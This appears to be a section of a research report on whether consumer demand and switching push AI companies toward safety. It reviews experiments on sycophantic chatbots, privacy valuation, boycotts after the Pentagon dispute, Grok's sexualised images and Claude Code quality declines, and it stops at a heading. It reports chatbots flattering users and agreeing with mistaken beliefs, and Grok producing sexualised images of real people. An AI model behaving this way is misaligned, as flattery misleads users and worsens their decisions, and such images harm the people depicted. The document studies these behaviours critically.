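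In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 Americans about AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. The product's purpose mattered most, with interest highest in practical uses and lowest in romance. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the mode of interaction did not. A company may struggle to offer more of both privacy and personalisation, because personalisation requires information about the user.

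### When users prefer the less safe chatbot

Unlike the experiments on accuracy and privacy, which test whether customers reward a better product, experiments on *sycophancy* test whether they reward a worse one. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and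 its morality 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

These percentages compare average ratings, so the last one doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. The comparison also favours the flattering chatbot, because the alternative chatbot took the other side. People may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

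In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Being able to switch freely therefore didn't protect people from flattery.

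In another of these experiments, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it over three weeks. Throughout that time, users of the sycophantic version rated it as more helpful than users of the neutral version rated theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Few would notice a difference that small or blame the chatbot for it. Participants were paid to finish, so the study can't show whether flattery improves retention.

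Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy. Before some of these decisions, they talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this effect is weak (p < 0.10). Their answers about reuse could determine which chatbot they got later, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

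The results are easier to reconcile when the alternatives are side by side.

| Experiment | What people discussed | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A past conflict of their own | One that treated their behaviour as unjustified | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral one and a challenging one | The sycophantic one |
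| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social decisions | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat sycophantic | The ordinary one |

The ordinary chatbot in the last experiment was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination than if it did not. It was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models the researchers tested. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, had to pass their neutral chatbot's answers through a second step to remove leftover praise. Users may therefore like roughly the amount of flattery that companies now supply and dislike much more or much less. The topic may also matter, since people want comfort about a quarrel more often than about an investment.

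If so, easy switching limits how much a company's chatbot can flatter users, but it also discourages the company from making the chatbot flatter them far less than is usual. A provider that made its chatbot strictly neutral could lose users who want emotional support to a more agreeable rival. Lock-in would reduce that loss. This is the clearest experimental evidence that easy switching could make a product less safe for its own users, though none of these experiments observed anyone changing provider.

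Training can also lead models to flatter users, even when the developer is a monopolist with no fear of losing customers. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so users who reward agreement teach models to agree.

The harm from flattery at current levels may be modest for many uses. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who consulted the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer than people who had no chatbot. Their choices also moved away from their first inclination, on average, despite the chatbot's one-sided arguments. These results are less reassuring for someone in a personal crisis, because the experiment didn't cover such decisions.

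### Whether users can tell

Customers can only punish sycophancy if they recognise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and the vast majority couldn't tell the two styles apart. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem, but the participant still believed the theory and so gave that chatbot a low rating for reliability. A company that relied on such ratings would be pushed to stop correcting people.

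Open flattery is easier to spot than agreement in a neutral tone. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida, 2026) summarises a study in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. When the chatbot both complimented users and changed its opinion to match theirs, they became sceptical. When it changed its opinion in a neutral tone, they often found it more authentic. Market pressure might therefore lead companies to remove the compliments and keep the agreement, which would make sycophancy harder to notice.

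Making a model friendlier can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after training for warmth, and tested each question with and without a user's mistaken belief. This separates errors a model makes anyway from errors it makes by agreeing with the user. Customers who choose the warmer model may not know they are giving up accuracy.

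Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could show whether better information would weaken the incentive to make AI flatter its users. It has 800 people answer questions and then rate an AI's answers to them. Some learn the correct answer before rating and others only afterwards. If people stop rewarding agreement once they know it was wrong, independent tests of accuracy could weaken the incentive to flatter. If they still reward it, information won't be enough to remove that incentive.

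### What people say and what they do

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues found a similar "stark disconnect" between concern and behaviour among 300 US ChatGPT users (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*).

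Zou attributes the gap mainly to a lack of knowledge. After adjusting for other differences, respondents who knew their assistant's training policy used an average of 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest corresponds to about 0.67 more, so whether knowledge or concern appears to matter more depends on the units. People who care about privacy may also read the policy because they already plan to protect themselves. Concern is so common that it can't explain much of the difference between users. Knowledge plausibly matters, but the survey doesn't prove that informing people would change what they do.

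People can be sincere despite this gap. Zou estimates that a plan whose only advantage was keeping conversations out of training would be worth about $3 a month to a typical user, so someone can be concerned and still sensibly refuse to pay $10 for it. Others may protect themselves by telling the chatbot less, as the woman who stopped logging in to ChatGPT did.

Survey answers can also be wrong because people want to look good. Ash and colleagues found that respondents expected others to be more interested in AI products than they said they were, especially for less socially acceptable uses such as romance. The researchers infer that stigma makes people understate their own demand. The wish to look good could also lead people to overstate how much they care about safety.

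Surveys that describe a safety lapse and let respondents switch with a single click probably overestimate how many customers would leave. Surveys can underestimate the number when a scandal makes the news and gives people a reason to act together.

### Harm to strangers

The studies cover the three kinds of safety very unevenly.

| | What researchers tested or asked about | What they found | What remains uncertain |
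|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stated accuracy of a health chatbot; reasons for continuing to use a tool | People pay for accuracy and stay for good answers | Whether they notice when accuracy is lower than they think |
| User safety: privacy | Human review, training, sponsored answers, data collection | High stated value for US users; no significant effect of data collection in the Hebei experiment | How many would pay or leave in practice |
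| User safety: sycophancy | Chatbots that agree more or less with the user | Many prefer agreement in personal matters, up to a point | Whether the preference affects subscriptions |
| Third-party safety | Almost nothing | – | Whether customers would give up anything to protect other people |

Safety for third parties has hardly been tested. None of these experiments varied whether a model would help a criminal, how an independent tester rated it, or how carefully the company checked it for catastrophic risks. Tolsdorf and colleagues left malicious use and large-scale harm out of their questionnaire because users can't observe them in a conversation. Lee and Yang (2025) registered a much larger choice experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, with about 5,000 people. The registration lists provider type, performance, access and price among the features that vary, but not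 safety.

A simple experiment could directly measure how much people would pay to protect strangers. Researchers could offer participants two assistants of equal quality, tell them that independent testers had found one more willing to help with fraud, and vary the price. Having participants choose a real subscription that they must keep would reduce the temptation to pick whichever option makes them look good. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which privacy labels affected people's willingness to buy internet-connected devices. Those labels protect the buyer, however, so their effect doesn't show that a label about harm to others would also influence purchases.

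The answer could also differ between individuals and companies. Everyone in these studies chose or judged products as an individual, but employers and schools provide many subscriptions. Only 28% of the people with a paid Copilot plan in Zou's survey had bought it themselves. A corporate buyer can demand test results before signing and has its own reputation to protect, but it may care more about price and compatibility with its existing software. Surveys of individual users can't show how corporate buyers weigh these concerns.

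## What users did after public controversies

Public controversies can show whether people act on the concerns they report in surveys. Millions of people learn something bad about an AI company on a known date, and records of downloads, use and payments may then show whether they leave. These are only rough natural experiments, because people aren't randomly assigned to hear the news, and companies also release models and buy advertising in the same weeks.

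The case with the most data is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. OpenAI probably lost only a small share of its users over it, while Claude, which had far fewer users, gained many relative to its size. When xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people, its usage went up.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's terms for military customers banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

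The next day, a Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said the agreement included the safeguards Anthropic had demanded, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Many users were unconvinced, and some posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude.

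*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. The table gives the US figures, each as a change from the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
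| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | – |

Claude's downloads thus doubled in two days, and on the Saturday it reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

Lee compares the 295% with an average of 9% over the previous 30 days. The 9% is the average change in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next, not the share of users who normally leave. Uninstalls can't have been growing steadily by 9% a day, because that would multiply them thirteenfold in a month. Averages of daily changes run high when a number fluctuates. If uninstalls fall from 100 to 50 and then return to 100, the changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% although nothing has changed overall. The usual number of daily uninstalls is a better baseline. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three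 times their level in the previous 30 days.

Even that can't show what share of users left unless we know the number of uninstalls. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, then over four days at triple that rate, an extra 0.8% of users would delete it. Some of them would keep using the website, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

Other changes also look smaller when compared with their baselines. ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so Saturday's total was only about 1% below Thursday's. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when there were just over 5,000. If all these figures refer to the same count, there were only about 50 on Friday.

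ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell over a weekend, when fewer people use it for work. Lee puts the drop from the previous week at 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday 2 March, though this may be because the working week had started.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If the same ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT's 3% rise that Monday added about 18 times as many people as Claude's 10% rise. If 1% of ChatGPT's users moved to Claude, Claude's audience would grow by about 60%. A controversy can therefore greatly increase a small company's audience while barely reducing the market leader's, which gives the leader less reason to avoid one.

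The QuitGPT boycott campaign was small relative to ChatGPT's user base. Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that the campaign started in January and claimed 2.5 million signatures by early March. That is about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and not all signers necessarily cancelled. Even if every signer had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or 2% of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

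On the Monday, Altman still acknowledged that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

### What lasted

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer than a weekend. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) found that US uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about three times their average. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports that they had fallen closer to normal by June. Claude led ChatGPT in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap between them stayed much narrower than before.

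ChatGPT nevertheless kept growing and reached a billion monthly app users in May. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it overtook TikTok to become the world's highest-earning app for the first time, while Claude rose two places to eighth. Any loss from the boycott was too small to stop OpenAI's app revenue from growing.

Claude seems to have kept many of its new users. In surveys of US adults by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, the share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. An extra 1.4% of adults is between three and four million people. But the first survey took place after Claude had topped the App Store, so there is no figure from before the dispute. The upward trend is also barely statistically significant, and it is not significant after correcting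 for having tested ten services.

The card-data firm Indagari tracks about 28 million US consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of paying Claude customers in Indagari's data rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and kept increasing after a spike in sign-ups in March. Anthropic said in March that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, but its figure isn't limited to Indagari's panel.

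The Next Web also suggests that Claude benefited from a second clash in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models. The card data can't support this claim because they end in May.

By autumn, Claude's app had 8% as many users as ChatGPT's and took in 21.8% as much money, according to 非凡产研's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026). In March, it had one user for every 60 of ChatGPT's, or less than 2% as many. The two estimates come from different sources, so the true growth may be smaller or larger.

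### Why people moved

Claude's popularity was rising before the dispute became a public fight. It ranked 124th in the US App Store on 28 January. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude climbed most of the way to the top before OpenAI signed any agreement. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February. That period included early coverage of the dispute, but Amodei's refusal came only in its last three days. Indagari also found that a record number of former Claude subscribers returned in February, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. They may have come back for its new models.

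Some users also left ChatGPT for political reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that one reason people gave for leaving was a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump group. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". For some users, cancelling ChatGPT may have been mainly a protest against the president, and an equally careful company whose politics they disliked might have gained no users.

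Many users were already unhappy with ChatGPT or moving to rivals. Its share of US chatbot app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, about two percentage points a month. Over the same period, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied an earlier backlash against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. Some of those users had built their work around the model, and others were emotionally attached to it. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) lists long-winded answers and sycophancy among the reasons to leave, along with ethics and politics.

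Leaving had also become easier because Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing memory from other chatbots. Some people may have disliked OpenAI for months and moved only when they could take their saved information with them.

The timing still points to the Pentagon deal as the main cause of the jump in uninstalls. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled on the day after Altman's announcement, which advertisements from three weeks earlier can't explain. Claude's growth over the following months is much harder to attribute, because all the other causes were still affecting it.

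### A company's stance and a product's safety

The users who left ChatGPT over the deal were objecting to what the military might do with OpenAI's models, a concern about third-party safety. The product itself had not changed between Friday and Saturday, and nobody had discovered that it leaked data or gave worse advice. Some customers, then, do act on behalf of strangers, a possibility the reputation models left out.

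But these users were reacting to a company's public position and had learned nothing new about how carefully either company tested its models. Amodei's one argument about product safety, that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", applied to OpenAI's models as much as to his own company's. Users also couldn't check whether OpenAI's contract really contained the same safeguards.

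A public refusal of a contract is easy to understand and makes the news, but users seldom hear when a company shortens its safety tests. The boycott therefore gives companies more incentive to make visible ethical commitments than to test carefully, though a company that makes such commitments may also test more carefully.

When there is no public controversy, complaints about AI apps are mostly about the service itself. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) analyzed 17,012 app-store reviews of six chatbots. The most negative topics were advertising (91% of reviews negative), logging in (89%), server reliability (83%) and subscription prices (73%). Claude had the highest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, but it also had a core of enthusiasts.

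### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon was a customer too, and it used its buying power against Anthropic's restrictions. The deal that OpenAI took over was worth up to $200 million. Replacing the full amount would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Anthropic may well have gained a good part of that number, but it couldn't have known this when it refused the Pentagon.

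Easy switching weakened Anthropic's position here, because the Pentagon could sign with a rival within hours. Removing Claude took longer, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered that it be done as soon as practical and within 180 days. A large buyer can therefore threaten to leave long before it has finished switching.

The designation also went further than an ordinary cancellation because it covered the use of Claude by the Pentagon's contractors. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advised these companies to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. So some businesses may leave Anthropic even if they like Claude and approve of its restrictions.

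Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 25 September 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

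If the ruling stands, companies will know that they can lose more than one contract by refusing. Consumers would have to reward a refusal enough to offset those losses, and only a company with a large consumer business could count on that.

### Grok gained users during its scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Unlike the Pentagon deal, this was a failure of the product itself, and it harmed identifiable people.

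Grok's reported usage rose during the backlash over sexualized images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites estimates from the data firm Apptopia that Grok's US market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Aigazine, citing the web-data firm Similarweb, reports that monthly users increased from about 47 million to just over 60 million and monthly downloads from about 11 million to 16 million. Sherwood News reported that the app climbed from 44th to fourth place in Apple's store while US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove it.

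Grok had been growing for months, so some of this increase would have happened anyway. But growth accelerated during the scandal. From 1.9% in January 2025, Grok's share rose by an average of about 1.1 percentage points a month until December, then by 3.8 points in January 2026. The news may have worked as free advertising, and some people may have come for the images. xAI may also have moved users to the app by limiting image generation on X to paying users while leaving the separate app and website largely unchanged.

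These user totals could hide departures, but a company watching them would see no penalty. The harmful feature may even have attracted some customers. In such cases, customers who can switch easily may move towards the less safe product.

The comparison with ChatGPT also suggests that outrage alone doesn't cause a boycott. The Grok scandal involved far more direct harm, but only the Pentagon dispute had an organised campaign to leave ChatGPT and an obvious rival to move to. Grok's users may also expect different things from a chatbot than ChatGPT's users do, and may view Grok's owner, Elon Musk, differently.

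### DeepSeek and the privacy warnings

The warnings about the Chinese company DeepSeek concerned user safety. In January 2025, its app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept user data on servers in China. Italy's data protection authority banned the service on 30 January, and several governments barred it from official devices.

Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, found that DeepSeek adoption stayed low in North America and Europe, where regulators and security agencies had warned against it most strongly. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. These differences are weak evidence of how much people value privacy, because American services are restricted in several of the countries where DeepSeek did well, and some Chinese phones come with its app installed.

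Christakis and Raj also point out that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, rose by 960% in nine months. Developers can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sending data to China, so this increase isn't evidence that users ignored the warnings about DeepSeek's app.

DeepSeek's downloads also fell in China, where European privacy rulings had little relevance. The monthly average dropped by 72% between the first and second quarters of 2025, to 22.6 million, according to Tech Edition (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* links the decline to a delayed new model and complaints about quality. A fall in Western downloads over the same months could have had the same causes. Monthly users in China fell by only 9%, so downloads can fall sharply while most existing users stay.

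South Korean authorities limited access to DeepSeek before users had to decide whether to leave. PBS reported that the company suspended downloads in February 2025 while it worked with the privacy regulator, but that people who already had the app could keep using it. Over the next ten weeks, DeepSeek let users exclude their prompts from training, introduced age checks and stopped new transfers of prompts to another Chinese company. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute this cooperation to the regulator's record of tough enforcement and to the value of the Korean market. The regulator, which could block new customers, got DeepSeek to fix specific faults, and there is no comparable sign that users achieved this by leaving.

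### What a convincing study would need

Researchers would first need records of the same people across several AI services, from some months before a controversy to at least six months after it. The card records come closest, but they leave out free users. Researchers could also run a short survey of people who cancel to learn why.

The study would also need a comparison group to show what would have happened without the controversy. A rival's users are a poor choice because comparing against them would count each switch between the two products twice. If ChatGPT and Claude each had 100 users and five moved from ChatGPT to Claude, the difference between them would be ten users, even though only five had left ChatGPT. It would be better to compare similar users of the same product who saw different amounts of news about the controversy.

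Suppose that 6% of subscribers normally cancel each month. After a scandal, 9% cancel in regions where local media cover it heavily and 7% in regions where they hardly mention it. The estimated effect of the heavier coverage is

(9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 2 percentage points.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both regions equally, such as a rival's new model. It assumes that cancellations would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, which researchers can partly check by comparing changes in earlier months. It would underestimate the full effect if many people in the second region heard the news online.

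Researchers should also choose the events before looking at usage data. Controversies become famous partly because users react to them, so a study of famous ones will overstate how often users leave. A fairer sample would include every data leak, harmful feature and failed safety test above a fixed level of severity, even those few people heard about. With enough events, researchers could compare failures that harmed users with those that harmed other people, and check whether more users leave when a good alternative is easy to switch to.

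## Switching, reliability and release speed in coding tools

Programmers can judge an AI coding tool sooner than most people can judge a chatbot's advice, because they run the code it writes. Anthropic's Claude Code, now the most widely used of these tools, had two well-documented declines in quality, in August 2025 and March 2026. Large surveys of developers took place before and after each. If users' ability to switch makes AI companies careful anywhere, it should in coding tools. Users got the faults fixed, but apparently more by complaining than by leaving, and Claude Code's share of developers kept growing.

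### What a developer can change

A coding tool has three layers. The first is the AI model, which writes the code. The second is the agent, software that gives the model access to files, runs its commands and decides when to ask for permission. Aslanyan and Amuto (2026) describe OpenAI's Codex as a layer of this kind, wrapped around the company's models. The third is the editor or terminal (a window for typed commands) through which the programmer works with the agent.

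Developers can switch models in seconds in a coding tool that offers several, and switching agents can be just as quick. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a report by the code editor maker JetBrains, lists Claude Agent, Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents available in the same chat window.

The setup around an agent, including written instructions, connections to other software, permissions and small scripts that run automatically, takes longer to move. The import tool described in OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* copies much of this from a rival's agent, along with the last 30 days of sessions. OpenAI advises users to review the result, especially any limits on what the agent may do. A developer who skips that review could end up with an agent that has looser limits than the old one, so switching can create a safety risk.

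These setups are getting larger. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,794 projects created since late August 2025 with a larger set of older ones. Among projects that contained files for coding agents, 21% of the newer ones had more than 1,000 lines in those files, compared with 12% of the older ones. Some of this setup can be reused with another agent, because many projects keep their instructions in AGENTS.md, a format several agents can read.

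A large company also has to change licences and retrain staff when it switches tools. Microsoft announced internally in spring 2026 that most of its engineers with Claude Code would lose it in about a month and should move to the command-line version of Copilot, made by its subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, stops just before this so that a management decision wouldn't look like a change in engineers' preferences. It therefore doesn't cover how long the move actually took.

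### Which tools developers use

JetBrains surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). It surveyed more than 15,000 between May and July. The table shows the share who used each tool at work.

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
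| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Claude Code and Codex together gained 34 percentage points, while Copilot and Cursor lost 14. At least 20 points of the growth therefore came from sources other than those losses, such as first-time users or people who added a tool without dropping another. The two surveys recruited and weighted their respondents differently, so part of the change may not be real. JetBrains also sells its own coding tools.

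Robbes and colleagues studied the traces that coding agents leave in published code. Claude Code was three times as common as Copilot in the newer projects but only slightly ahead in the older ones. Teams may choose a tool when they start a project and then stay with it. The comparison is rough because some agents leave no signature in the code they write.

Copilot is strongest in companies with more than 5,000 employees, where 40% of developers used it in January. But Orosz (2026) wrote in *Deepdive* in February that almost every tech company seemed to be changing its programming tools, whereas eighteen months earlier most had simply bought Copilot licences.

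Estimates of multihoming vary widely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 900 readers of a newsletter for software engineers. According to Chris (2026), in *We're All Juggling 4 AI Tools Now and Pretending That's Normal*, 70% of them used two to four AI tools and another 15% used five or more. The JetBrains figures suggest much less overlap. The shares of the seven tools in its summer report add up to 110% of developers, and 90% of developers used some coding agent every week, so each user had an average of about 1.2 of these tools. The newsletter's readers probably try more new tools than most programmers do.

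Developers who have two tools installed can move their work from one to the other without cancelling anything. Companies compete for that work with generous usage allowances. On 13 May 2026, OpenAI offered businesses two free months of Codex if they switched from a rival (Vaughan, 2026, *The Agentic Pricing Wars*). Within hours, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) calls OpenAI's offer an attack on Claude's lock-in. In late September, OpenAI halved the allowance on its $200 plan relative to its cheapest paid tier for coding, and Schmalbach (2026), in *Codex Users Are Fleeing to Claude Code*, reported that users were going back. That is one developer's account, and the JetBrains survey ended two months earlier, too soon to capture any such shift.

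The boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal had no obvious effect on Codex. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI was losing any developers because of the protest, and by the summer Codex had five times its January share.

### The bugs of August 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced this to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poor wording too often. The bugs affected Claude's models in general, including for programmers using Claude Code.

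The longest-running bug began on 5 August and lasted until 4 September. It got worse from 29 August, according to the company notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). If the bug had struck at random, a programmer who sent 20 requests in that hour would have had a 97% chance of at least one bad answer. But one bad answer looks much like an ordinary mistake, so it takes many reports to show that something has changed.

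Anthropic had fixes or workarounds in place for all three bugs by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Five days later it published a technical explanation, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), in which it denied ever lowering quality because of high demand and said it would change its internal processes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

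### The decline of March and April 2026

Six months later, Claude Code got worse again. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, points out that this time the faults were in the agent around the models, not in the models themselves, so developers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes.

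| Change to Claude Code | Purpose | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | Faster, cheaper sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, after its tests found only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It told users about the change in a message in the product. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on the default. Anthropic then restored the old default for everyone.

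Old reasoning was meant to be deleted once per session, but a bug caused it to be deleted again at every later step. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

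Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between steps. A broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop in performance.

Some evidence suggests that fast releases contributed. Claude Code's 10 April fix was version 2.1.101 and its 20 April fix was version 2.1.116, which suggests about 15 versions in ten days. At that speed, it is hard to tell which change caused a complaint. But the same speed let Anthropic withdraw the last change after four days. The company's account also describes tests that were too narrow, rather than tests that were skipped.

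Pressure to save computing power may have mattered as much as pressure to release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company said that fast-growing demand had strained its infrastructure but denied deliberately lowering the quality of its models. If the speculation is right, Claude Code got worse partly because it was gaining so many customers. The same could happen to any popular product that gains users faster than its maker can add capacity.

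Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Other users sent detailed reports, and Anthropic credits those who posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Customers who leave without explaining why give a company much less information about what to fix. Many users also resented Anthropic's early suggestions that they were largely to blame.

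Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every change to the tool's built-in instructions more broadly. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the tool less capable. If it keeps these promises, customer complaints will have made it release some changes more slowly.

### Whether customers left

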